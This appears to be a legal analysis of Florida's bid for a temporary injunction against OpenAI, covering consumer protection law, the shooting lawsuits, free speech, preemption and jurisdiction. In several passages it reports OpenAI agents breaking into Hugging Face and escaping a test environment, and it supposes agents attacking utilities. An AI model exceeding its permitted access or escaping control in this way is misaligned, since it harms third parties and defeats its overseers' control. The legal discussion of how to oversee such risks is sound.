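### OpenAI's defenses in the shooting suits

OpenAI's arguments in private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting suggest how it may answer Florida. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed a federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, had sued in May.

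In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product, and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In an earlier motion in one suit, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

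The argument that ChatGPT is a product has a serious basis. Product liability law developed around physical things like cars and ladders, and courts have often refused to apply it to the ideas in a book. In her complaint, Joshi treats ChatGPT as something OpenAI designs, distributes and sells by subscription, with missing safety features as the defect. A federal judge in Florida accepted a similar argument in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. She allowed product claims about the design of the Character.AI app rather than the ideas in its conversations. This early ruling does not bind a state judge, but it makes OpenAI's position harder to defend.

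If OpenAI won this argument, the two product liability counts might fail, but Florida would lose little of its case for an injunction because FDUTPA covers services as well as goods.

The argument about a third party's crime could be more damaging. Facts about guns and crowded buildings are easy to find, and Ikner decided to shoot. Joshi answers that the conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning to hurt people. She says OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to stop helping and to alert a human reviewer. She also told the court that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

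Her argument is fairly strong if the warning signs in the full logs were as clear as she alleges. But it supports better monitoring of the chatbot, which OpenAI could add without training a new model. Even if Florida proves everything it alleges about the shooting, it may not have a good reason to stop development.

OpenAI could not easily use the same defense for the agent break-ins. No public report identifies an outside criminal who directed the agents into Hugging Face, and OpenAI was running the test itself. Florida therefore has a much simpler argument about who caused the break-ins than about who caused the shooting, but the break-ins are harder to connect to consumers in the state.

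## Florida's test for a temporary injunction

Anyone who wants a temporary injunction in Florida normally has to prove four things:

- they have a substantial likelihood of winning the lawsuit
- they will suffer irreparable harm without the order
- they have no adequate remedy at law, which means that money awarded later would not repair the harm
- the order would serve the public interest

The judge must support each point with "clear, definite, and unequivocally sufficient factual findings", according to the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2012). When the attorney general sues under FDUTPA, Florida appeals courts require only a substantial likelihood of success, which makes the test much easier to meet. The state could get an order against misleading safety claims under this standard. The standard helps far less with the development clause, because the main weakness there is the legal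 claim itself.

### Why the state has less to prove

FDUTPA's enforcement provision, section 501.207, allows the state to sue anyone who "has violated, is violating, or is otherwise likely to violate" the act. The text, in the Florida Senate's *Remedies of enforcing authority* (2022), contains no test for temporary orders, so judges had to develop one. In *Millennium Communications & Fulfillment, Inc. v. Office of Atty. Gen* (2000), an appeals court in Miami relied on the legislature's express authorization for the state to seek injunctions. The Florida District Courts of Appeal (2019) later called likelihood of success the state's "sole burden". The idea is that legislators have already decided that unfair and deceptive practices harm the public, so judges don't need to decide it again in every case.

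Under FDUTPA, the state does not even need a presumption of irreparable harm, which Florida courts apply under some other statutes. In *State Dept. of Environmental Regulation v. Kaszyk* (1991), the state sought a temporary injunction against the owner of two trailer parks in the Florida Keys whose sewage plants did not meet state standards. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed. It presumed irreparable harm because the legislature had passed the statute to protect public health and safety and had empowered an agency to seek injunctions. Florida could cite *Kaszyk* for its nuisance claim, which also rests partly on a statute that lets the attorney general sue. But a defendant can usually try to rebut a presumption, so *Kaszyk* would help the state less than the FDUTPA rule.

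OpenAI could argue that the courts have read too much into FDUTPA. The Florida House's *Injunction to restrain violation*, part of the state's food safety law, expressly allows an injunction even if the state has an adequate remedy at law. Legislators left those words out of FDUTPA's section 501.207. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of a federal statute and required the National Labor Relations Board to meet the full four-part test. That ruling does not bind Florida courts on Florida law, and a judge in Highlands County has to follow the state decisions unless the appeals court for that area has ruled otherwise. Since 2023 that court has been the Sixth District Court of Appeal, which could disagree with the other district courts. A careful judge would therefore make findings on all four points.

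The state can also lose under the easier test. In *Storer Communications, Inc. v. State, Dept. of Legal Affairs* (1991), an appeals court reversed a temporary injunction that the attorney general had won over the marketing of a new cable channel, Encore.

The easier test covers only violations of FDUTPA. If training an unreleased model is not "trade or commerce", legislators have not judged it harmful, and Florida would have to prove the harm.

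### Notice, evidence and the bond

Under Florida Rule of Civil Procedure 1.610, a judge can grant a temporary injunction without notifying the other side only if the applicant shows by sworn facts that irreparable injury will occur before the opponent can be heard, and the applicant's lawyer explains why notice is unnecessary. Florida called such an order a temporary restraining order until 1984, and federal courts still do.

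Appeals courts take the notice requirement seriously. In *Beatty v. Aher* (2008), a dispute between neighbors over a driveway, one side's lawyer wanted a hearing on a Wednesday or Thursday, but the other side's lawyer was free only on Friday. The first lawyer won an order at an emergency hearing held without notice, and the appeals court reversed it. OpenAI has had lawyers in Florida's case since the summer, so the state would have no good reason not to notify them.

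Notice also lets the state use more evidence, because without notice a judge may consider only affidavits and sworn pleadings. In the June complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", which means the state thinks it is true but cannot vouch for it firsthand. A judge should not treat those allegations as proof, so Florida will need the additional evidence.

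FDUTPA relaxes the hearsay rule somewhat. The state may use a trustworthy secondhand statement to supplement other evidence if it could not reasonably obtain anything better. It must also tell the opponent in advance who made the statement and where that person lives. This exception is unlikely to make the Axios count of tens of thousands of incidents admissible, because Florida would have to identify the people behind the number, and OpenAI's own records would probably be better evidence.

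A private applicant must also post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the injunction was wrongly granted. When the state is the applicant, the judge may waive the bond. Suppose the development clause cost OpenAI $5 million a day and an appeals court overturned it after 200 days. OpenAI would have lost $1 billion, and without a bond it would probably recover none of it. A mistaken misrepresentation order would cost OpenAI much less, because it could run the old advertisements again.

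### Preserving the existing situation or changing it

A temporary injunction is supposed to keep things as they are until the court can decide the case. *Florida preliminary injunctions must merely preserve the status quo*, by the law firm Shutts, describes a 2022 case about a property manager who had ended a management agreement. At the owners' request, a trial judge ordered the manager to provide a final accounting and related documents. The appeals court reversed because the order gave the owners something new instead of preserving the existing situation. At the time, that court heard appeals from Highlands County, so a judge there would have particular reason to follow the decision.

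Judges can order a party to act before trial, but they generally want a clearer case to do so than they would to prohibit something. The development clause would bar OpenAI from developing models until it had found a reviewer, built controls that satisfied the reviewer and obtained approval. These conditions make the clause much closer to an order to set up a new system than to a prohibition.

Florida courts usually define the status quo as the situation just before the dispute began. That definition favors OpenAI, which had been training new models for years by then. The state had a better argument on the day it filed, when OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models and an order could have kept that pause in place. OpenAI resumed training three days later.

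The argument for preserving the existing situation does not protect clearly illegal conduct. The trailer parks in *Kaszyk* were already discharging sewage when the state went to court, and the appeals court did not treat the pollution as a situation worth preserving. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether Florida can show that OpenAI's training breaks the law.

### Applying the test to safety claims

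Florida's attorney general often seeks bans on misrepresentation like this one. In the *Traffic Jam Events Motion for Temporary Injunction*, the state asked a judge to stop a company from mailing offers of a COVID-19 "stimulus" that were really advertisements for used cars. The state argued that the supposed stimulus had no value. A claim about an AI model is harder to check, but the legal question is similar.

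Florida has a reasonable chance of success in challenging at least some of OpenAI's statements. The slogan that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is specific enough for a judge to compare with test results. As evidence about reliability, the Florida Attorney General cites in the complaint an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. That figure covers several companies' products, and ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, so OpenAI has a decent defense on general accuracy. A judge might also treat Altman's remark about a pocket team of experts as ordinary sales talk. But the judge could temporarily bar OpenAI from making the teen safety statement and leave the others for trial.

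Under the FDUTPA rule, that would be enough. If the judge required the other three points as well, Florida could probably prove them:

- **Irreparable harm:** A parent may let a child use ChatGPT because of a safety claim, and a later payment cannot undo what happens to the child.
- **No adequate remedy at law:** Many people use ChatGPT for free, so a refund would not help them.
- **Public interest:** Accurate safety information helps families, and OpenAI loses little by changing an advertisement.

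Under rule 1.610, an injunction must describe the forbidden acts "in reasonable detail", without referring to another document. FindLaw's *Five Things to Remember in Florida Non-Compete Injunctions* describes a 1989 case in which an appeals court faulted an injunction for not listing the customers it covered. A ban on "misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety" would have much the same defect. The judge could fix it by quoting the slogan in the order and forbidding OpenAI to use it in Florida until the trial.

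### Applying the test to model development

Florida will have difficulty meeting the first requirement for the development clause, a likelihood of success. Its claims concern a chatbot that OpenAI offers to consumers, and they give the state only a weak basis for controlling training. Likelihood of success is the only requirement the state must prove even under the easier test, so the judge could refuse the clause without deciding how dangerous OpenAI's models are.

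If the judge went on to consider irreparable harm, Florida would have serious evidence but would also have to predict future harm. The state can cite the Hugging Face break-in as proof that OpenAI has lost control of its agents before. It also relies on warnings from people close to the company. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said on joining OpenAI's board in September that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Slashdot. His statement is better evidence of urgency than Altman's warnings from 2015 and 2023 because it comes from a board member and concerns the near term.

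Other parts of the motion weaken this argument. The state's lawyers call OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" and write that only divine grace has kept the company's agents from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid "yet". Florida can seek an injunction before a blackout happens, but courts want proof that an injury is likely, and the lawyers concede that the worst injuries have not happened.

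Florida would easily show that it has no adequate remedy at law. If an agent disabled a city's water supply, damages would not give people water that week, and the losses could exceed what OpenAI could pay.

The public interest is much harder to judge. Slashdot reports that the motion also cites an OpenAI essay, "An Alien Mind", and an open letter signed by 1,300 industry workers. Both support mandatory slowdowns of frontier work if they become necessary. This shows that many informed people would accept some legal restraint, but it is weaker support for an order from one Florida circuit court against one company. Such an order could delay safer models while competitors carried on.

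Even a judge who agreed with Florida on all four points could not sign the clause as reporters describe it. An appeals court wrote in 1985, in a passage quoted by FindLaw, that a party under an injunction "should not be left in doubt" about what it must do. OpenAI would not know what counts as a new model, who may approve its guardrails or what standard they must meet. The judge would have to write these requirements into the order itself, because the order may not rely on another document, such as OpenAI's own safety framework or a federal standard. Relying on a later approval letter would raise a similar problem, because whether training was legal would depend on a document that does not yet exist.

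A narrower order could meet the rule. For example, the judge could forbid OpenAI from training a frontier model with live internet access, and define "frontier model" by the amount of computing used in training. OpenAI could understand that order, and an expert could test compliance. The burden would be small, because OpenAI says it already trains without live access. The state would still need a legal claim that covers training, but it would be asking the judge for much less.

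### Whether the pause weakened the case for urgency

OpenAI could argue that it has already fixed the problem, so the state no longer needs an order. Courts are wary of this argument because a defendant could stop when sued and resume once the case ended. Under the doctrine of voluntary cessation, stopping the conduct does not by itself defeat a request for an injunction.

In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), the government had sued a man named John Hancock for sitting on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned soon afterward. The U.S. Supreme Court held that his resignations did not end the case. But it upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction, because the government had not shown enough danger that he would serve on competing boards again.

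Similarly, FDUTPA lets the state sue someone who "has violated" the act as well as someone who is still violating it. The September pause is a poor reason to refuse an injunction, because OpenAI has already resumed training. The controls it added are more relevant, because if they work, another escape is less likely and evidence from June and July overstates the present danger. Florida would have to show, perhaps with records of incidents since 1 October, that the new controls are inadequate or that OpenAI might drop them.

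FDUTPA lets the attorney general end a case by accepting a written assurance of voluntary compliance, which would be firmer than a public statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI later broke the assurance, the state could use that failure as initial proof of a violation, which OpenAI would have to rebut. OpenAI could promise, for instance, to keep live internet access out of training. Florida would then have an enforceable commitment without having to win the argument about trade or commerce.

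Florida can also be criticized for waiting almost four months after it sued on 1 June to ask for a temporary injunction. The dispute over federal jurisdiction explains much of the delay, and the worst agent incidents came to light after June, so the delay does little to weaken the case for the development clause. It is harder to excuse for the safety slogans, which the state had already quoted in its complaint.

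### Contempt and appeal

If OpenAI disobeyed an injunction, the judge could hold it in contempt and fine it, for example for each day until it complied. The judge could also punish individuals, in principle even with jail. Under rule 1.610, an injunction would bind OpenAI's officers, employees and lawyers, and anyone who knowingly helped the company break it. It might not cover a cloud provider that only rented computers to OpenAI, but it probably would cover one that helped hide a forbidden training run.

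Either side could appeal immediately to the Sixth District. That court would review the order for legal errors and abuse of the trial judge's discretion, without holding a new hearing on the evidence. An order with vague terms or thin findings would be easy to challenge, which is another reason for the judge to prefer a narrow one.

If the judge granted the injunction, an appeal by OpenAI would not automatically suspend it. The company would have to ask for a stay and obey the injunction until it got one. An appeal by the state, however, usually does suspend the ruling it challenges. If the judge later canceled the injunction, Florida's appeal might therefore keep it in force for months.

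OpenAI could also ask the trial judge at any time to dissolve or change the order, for example if a reviewer stopped responding or if OpenAI urgently needed to train a fix into an existing model. The judge would have to hear the request within five days after OpenAI applied for a hearing, but the rule sets no deadline for the decision.

### How the court would learn of a violation

A training run is much harder to detect than continued use of a forbidden slogan, which anyone in Highlands County could notice. It might take place in a data center in another state, under an internal code name, and look from outside like any other heavy use of computers.

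The state could demand records and question employees under oath. In *Attorney General v. Millennium* (2001), a three-judge panel threw out an order that had kept the attorney general from obtaining evidence in a FDUTPA case. But Florida would need to know what to ask for, and OpenAI would resist disclosing trade secrets. An employee might come forward, though employees who depend on the company for salary and shares have good reason to keep quiet.

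Without help from someone inside OpenAI, the court would probably not learn of a forbidden training run until the company announced the finished model. By then, the training Florida wanted to prevent would be over. The judge could fine OpenAI or delay the release, but could not undo any escape that had happened during training.

A workable order would therefore have to make OpenAI report on itself. The judge could require a sworn notice before each large training run, stating the run's purpose, size and security controls, and have a court-appointed expert compare those notices with the company's computing logs. FDUTPA allows the court to charge a magistrate's expenses to a defendant that has violated the act or is likely to. The expert would still depend on OpenAI for complete logs. Someone trying to hide a run could split it into smaller jobs or label it as routine testing, so the expert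 would need enough access to check what the computers had actually done.

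## Free speech, federal law and conduct outside Florida

Even if Florida proved every claim in its complaint, the Constitution and federal statutes would limit what a state judge could order. OpenAI has used these limits very little so far. Its only reported legal arguments in Florida's case concern which court should hear it. The others in the table are available to OpenAI, but no public report shows that it has made them in this case. (Preemption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law.)

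| Limit | Raised by OpenAI in this case? | Part of the order most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | Not reported | Ban on minors, rules on ChatGPT's manner, development clause |
| Federal jurisdiction based on COPPA | Yes, and OpenAI lost | None directly |
| Ordinary preemption under COPPA | Not reported | Rule on children's data |
| Section 230 | Not reported | Rules on ChatGPT's answers |
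| Federal policy against state AI rules | Not reported | Development clause |
| Commerce Clause | Not reported | Development clause |
| Personal jurisdiction | Not reported | Everything that would bind Altman |

### ChatGPT's answers as speech

The First Amendment generally bars the government, including courts, from restricting speech because of its content, unless the restriction is narrowly drawn and serves a compelling purpose. It does not protect misleading advertising, so it poses little obstacle to Florida's case over the safety slogans. The rules on first-person language and long conversations are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because they would control what ChatGPT writes to adults.

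The closest decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a Florida teenager's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

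OpenAI's best argument is probably its users' right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad. The Court relied on the readers' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. An adult in Tampa who wants ChatGPT's opinion of a novel could make a similar claim, whether or not a model can "speak".

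OpenAI could also argue that its staff express themselves through the model. EFF and CDT (2025), two digital rights groups, filed a brief in *Garcia* that cites OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. The Florida Attorney General relies on the same kind of document to argue that the state's courts have jurisdiction over OpenAI's nonprofit, alleging that the nonprofit publishes the "Model Specifications" that govern ChatGPT. That allegation would make it awkward for the state to argue that nobody at OpenAI decides how ChatGPT expresses itself. But if OpenAI claims ChatGPT's answers as its own expression, it will have more trouble disowning the harmful ones.

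Law360 reported that Vandana Joshi, who is suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, responded that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, so OpenAI has apparently raised it in that case. Florida would probably also distinguish conduct from speech and say it is regulating the design of a product that deceives people about what it is.

That is a reasonable basis for some kind of rule, but a ban on the word "I" goes much further than it needs to. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), which concerned a Florida judge's order against abortion protesters, the Supreme Court held that even a content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary. A regular notice that ChatGPT is a machine would deal with most of the deception without requiring OpenAI to change how the chatbot drafts every sentence.

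### Training a model as speech

No court has settled whether training a model is speech. The closest decisions are about computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to Florida. A website had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech, but it upheld the injunction against posting the program because the judge had targeted what it did when someone ran it.

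Florida can describe the development clause in the same way. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they ran commands on other people's computers, and hacking is not protected speech. A rule that keeps a model in training off the internet would target that danger, whatever the model might later write, which makes it the easiest part of the clause to defend under the First Amendment.

A ban on all new models is harder to defend. OpenAI would compare it to a restriction on printing presses. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper because it taxed the means of publishing, even though ink and paper are not themselves speech. A model is a means of producing text, and millions of people use OpenAI's models for writing.

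The third party's role further weakens the state's case. When the government requires permission before someone speaks, the Supreme Court requires clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. It set out most of those conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The reported version of the development clause has no standard and no deadline. If a judge decided that training was speech, those omissions alone would almost certainly defeat the clause.

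The First Amendment would still apply if Florida called OpenAI a public nuisance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed a state judge's order shutting down a scandal newspaper under a nuisance statute, because the order was censorship. But in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookstore as a nuisance because customers were using it for prostitution, which had nothing to do with the books. The agent incidents look closer to *Arcara* than to *Near*, unlike the complaints about ChatGPT's tone.

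### Minors' access to ChatGPT

Minors have First Amendment rights, though weaker ones than adults have. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that the state had no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. OpenAI would start from this case, because teenagers use ChatGPT for algebra and history as well as for the conversations described in Florida's complaint.

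Recent rulings have been more favorable to states. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. It applied a more lenient test than it had in *Brown*, reasoning that the burden on adults was incidental. Two months later, in *NetChoice v. Fitch*, the Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent on social media while a challenge continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

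Florida's own precedent is HB 3, a 2024 state law that keeps children under 14 off certain social media platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. It applies to platforms that many children use for hours a day and that have features such as endless scrolling. A federal trial judge blocked the law, but in November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, let Uthmeier enforce it during his appeal. Two of the three judges thought the law probably regulated addictive features rather than the content of speech.

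That reasoning supports restricting how ChatGPT holds teenagers' attention. It gives weaker support to the ban Florida wants, which would apply up to the age of 18 and has no reported exception for parental consent. Florida's legislature lets a 16-year-old open a social media account without a parent's consent, so a judge would ask why the same teenager needs more protection from ChatGPT. Florida could answer that ChatGPT has helped people plan suicides, but that is a serious answer only if OpenAI cannot fix the problem with a less restrictive measure. An order modeled on HB 3, with parental consent for older teenagers, would have a much better chance in court.

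*Paxton* also offers limited support for requiring age checks on ChatGPT, because the Texas law in that case covers only sites where more than a third of the material is sexual material harmful to minors. Adults who use ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, such as understanding a tax form, could fairly object to showing identification first.

### Why the federal court sent the case back

Mealey's reported that Judge Aileen Cannon remanded the case because she found that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law, and that "complete preemption" did not apply.

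Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of cases. A company sued under state law can often move the case to federal court if the plaintiff is from another state, but OpenAI could not, because a state is not a citizen of any state for this purpose. OpenAI instead had to show that Florida's suit arose under federal law, which a court normally decides by looking at the plaintiff's claims and ignoring the defenses.

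An exception lets federal courts hear a state claim that depends on a disputed federal question, if the question matters to the federal system as a whole and hearing it would not upset the usual division of work between state and federal courts. The Supreme Court applied this exception in *Grable & Sons v. Darue Engineering* (2005), a land dispute that depended on whether federal tax authorities had given proper notice of a seizure. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI argued that the exception also applied to Florida's children's data count, partly because applying COPPA to "artificial intelligence research services" raised a new question.

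Florida told Cannon that the COPPA violations were only one of several theories supporting its consumer protection claims, WQCS reported. The state also called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). That was too strong, because the fourth count rests almost entirely on COPPA, and one federal count is usually enough to bring a whole case into federal court. But *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986) favored the state. In that case, families claimed that a drug company was negligent because it had broken federal labeling rules, and the Supreme Court held that this did not make their suit a federal one.

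Complete preemption is a different route to federal court. In a few areas, such as some claims about employee benefits, Congress has replaced state law so thoroughly that courts treat a state claim as a federal one from the start. Cannon found that COPPA does not replace state law to that extent.

Cannon's ruling leaves open ordinary preemption, the defense that federal law forbids Florida to enforce its claim even if the state proves it. She did not need to decide whether that defense is valid, because the Supreme Court held in *Caterpillar v. Williams* (1987) that a defendant cannot move a case to federal court merely because it has such a defense. The Highlands County judge will have to decide the question if OpenAI raises it. Federal law generally bars appeals from this kind of remand, so the case is unlikely to return to federal court unless Florida adds a federal issue to its complaint.

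### Whether COPPA blocks the rule on children's data

COPPA has its own preemption clause, which stops states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with the way the act treats the same conduct. So the argument is about how different a state rule must be to count as inconsistent.

In *Jones v. Google* (2023), children and their parents sued under several states' laws, alleging that Google had tracked children who watched YouTube. Google said COPPA blocked the claims. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed, reasoning that a state rule that forbids the same thing as the federal rule does not contradict it. The decision does not bind Florida's courts, but it is persuasive, and the state's request mostly follows COPPA.

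But the permanent order that the Florida Attorney General requested in June leaves out the actual knowledge requirement. A temporary order with the same wording would make OpenAI liable even when a ten-year-old had convincingly claimed to be 30, which Congress chose not to do. OpenAI would then have a good argument that federal law preempts the order, but the judge could remove most of that argument by adding the word "knowingly".

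OpenAI could also object to how Florida is enforcing the rule. COPPA lets state attorneys general sue in federal court after notifying the Federal Trade Commission, which can then join the case. Florida sued Meta that way in 2023, under Uthmeier's predecessor, Ashley Moody. Against OpenAI, Florida is using the same federal standard within a state claim, which avoids both the notice and the federal court. *Jones* suggests this is allowed, even though it looks like a way around Congress's procedure, because nothing in COPPA makes the federal route exclusive.

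This has little effect on the rest of the order, because COPPA does not cover teenagers aged 13 to 17 or address whether an agent can escape a test environment.

### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state law. The Florida Supreme Court read it broadly in *Doe v. America Online* (2001). A mother sued the company because a user had advertised sexual images of her 11-year-old son in its chat rooms, and the court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claims. A Highlands County judge has to follow that decision.

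The phrase about someone else's information is the difficulty for OpenAI, because a company loses the protection for material it helped create, even in part. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website was partly responsible for discriminatory housing profiles because it had made users answer questions about sex and sexual orientation. ChatGPT contributes far more than a questionnaire does, since it writes the whole answer.

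OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only rearranges what people wrote in its training data and what the user typed. That argument is reasonably strong when the chatbot searches the web and quotes a page, but weak when it writes a suicide note that no one had written before. At the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond choosing among other people's material and so would not be protected. His remark was not a ruling, but it is a fair reading of Section 230.

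No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's developer. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, which suggests that its lawyers also doubted that the law applied. Section 230 is close to irrelevant to the agent incidents, because holding OpenAI responsible for a break-in would not treat it as a publisher.

### Federal policy against state AI rules

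The Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI separately. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. Under the order, states with those laws could lose some broadband money.

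The order also told White House advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI rules, except child safety protections. The recommendations that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 would similarly let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers. But states could not regulate AI development, which the administration considers an interstate matter that affects national security.

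Florida's request falls on both sides of that line. The administration's proposal would allow most of the limits on minors, and FDUTPA is a general consumer law. But the development clause does almost exactly what the White House wants to stop states from doing. OpenAI could quote the recommendations to show that the federal government thinks a Florida judge should not decide how companies train models.

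But a recommendation does not have the force of law, and there was no public sign by 5 December 2026 that Congress had passed a general preemption statute. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself either. The nearest case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners, to comply with an international court's ruling, and the Supreme Court held that it did not bind Texas. OpenAI's best counterargument is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), where the Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's agreements with other countries. Voluntary pledges by six American companies are far from comparable to those agreements, though the talks with China on AI might eventually produce something that is.

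In April 2026 the Justice Department also joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. That case concerned a statute written for AI, so it is a poor guide to a suit under FDUTPA. The department could still file a statement of the federal government's interests in the Highlands County case, as federal law allows in any state court, but no public report shows that it has.

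The administration may not want to oppose Florida's suit. Republicans govern the state, and Politico's headline, *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America*, reflects the political difficulty. The administration would be opposing an ally in a case about teenagers' deaths and runaway agents, two months after it began asking the same companies for safety commitments. A short brief against the development clause alone would be easier to write, and it could matter a good deal to a judge who already had doubts.

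### Controlling work done in California

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

The dormant Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to interfere with interstate commerce, looked like a serious obstacle to state laws that affected business elsewhere until *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all of the farms were in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farming in Iowa. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It held that large practical effects in other states do not by themselves make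 a state law invalid under the clause, so long as the law treats local and outside businesses alike.

*Ross* makes an order that restricts only the release of models fairly safe. If Florida may ban the sale of pork because of how a farmer in Iowa raised the pig, it can probably ban a chatbot because of how a company in San Francisco trained it. The state could even influence training indirectly, through an order that lets OpenAI offer new models in Florida only if an outsider has approved the controls used to train them. OpenAI could then either meet that condition or not offer the models in Florida.

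A direct ban on training takes away that choice. The California law in *Ross* did not order anyone in Iowa to stop raising pigs. The Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate dealings outside the state with no connection to it. OpenAI would argue that a training run in another state, for a model that might never reach Florida, is that kind of dealing.

*BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996) would also help OpenAI. An Alabama jury had punished BMW for secretly repainting damaged cars, apparently counting cars it had sold in other states. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish the company in order to change conduct that was lawful where it happened and did not affect Alabamians. Florida would reply that an AI agent that escapes from a computer in California can break into a Miami hospital's computers as easily as a San Francisco hospital's. That is true and is the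 best justification for applying Florida law to conduct outside the state, though the argument would be stronger if Florida could point to a victim in the state.

A judge can also strike down a measure if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefit. The pork producers' challenge failed under this test. OpenAI would have a stronger argument, since a halt to training would delay products for customers in every state, and only about 7% of the country's population lives in Florida. But the justices in *Ross* disagreed about how far judges should weigh burdens against benefits, if at all, and a trial judge may prefer to avoid doing so by limiting the order to Florida.

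### Power over the companies and Altman

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the defendant. Florida's law on out-of-state defendants lists acts that qualify, including doing business in the state or committing a wrong there. The Constitution also requires that the defendant has deliberately dealt with the state and that the claim arises from or relates to those dealings.

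Florida should have little trouble establishing jurisdiction over OpenAI for the chatbot claims. In *Ford Motor v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let Montana's courts hear a suit over a crash there, although Ford had originally sold the car in another state, because Ford advertised, sold and serviced that model in Montana. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida and earns OpenAI millions of dollars a year from them.

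Florida's case is not equally strong against all five companies. It is stronger against the one that runs the subscriptions and the one that builds and markets ChatGPT. Florida is suing OpenAI Holdings because it owns the technology, and OpenAI Global because it is the parent of the company that runs the service, but courts usually require more than ownership. Losing the case against those two would not matter much if the other companies train the models, but the complaint leaves unclear whether they do.

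Florida's earlier suit against Meta over children's privacy suggests that jurisdiction could be an obstacle. In November 2024 a judge in California held that the Florida federal court where the state had filed the suit lacked jurisdiction over most of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* (2024). The problem was probably personal jurisdiction, since federal courts can hear COPPA claims. Other courts have been more favorable to states. Vermont's highest court, for example, held in 2025 that the state could sue Meta in its own courts over Instagram's design because the company had sought out young users there.

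Jurisdiction is harder to establish for the development clause, even under *Ford*. OpenAI's business in Florida is ChatGPT, and the Hugging Face break-in came from a test with no reported connection to the state or to ChatGPT's customers there. OpenAI could accept the court's jurisdiction over the chatbot claims and still dispute it for any new claim about the agents. If the court does have jurisdiction over the company, however, the location of the conduct is no longer a complete defense. Courts have long been able to order a defendant before them to do or stop doing something in another state, and Florida could collect fines from OpenAI's revenue within its borders.

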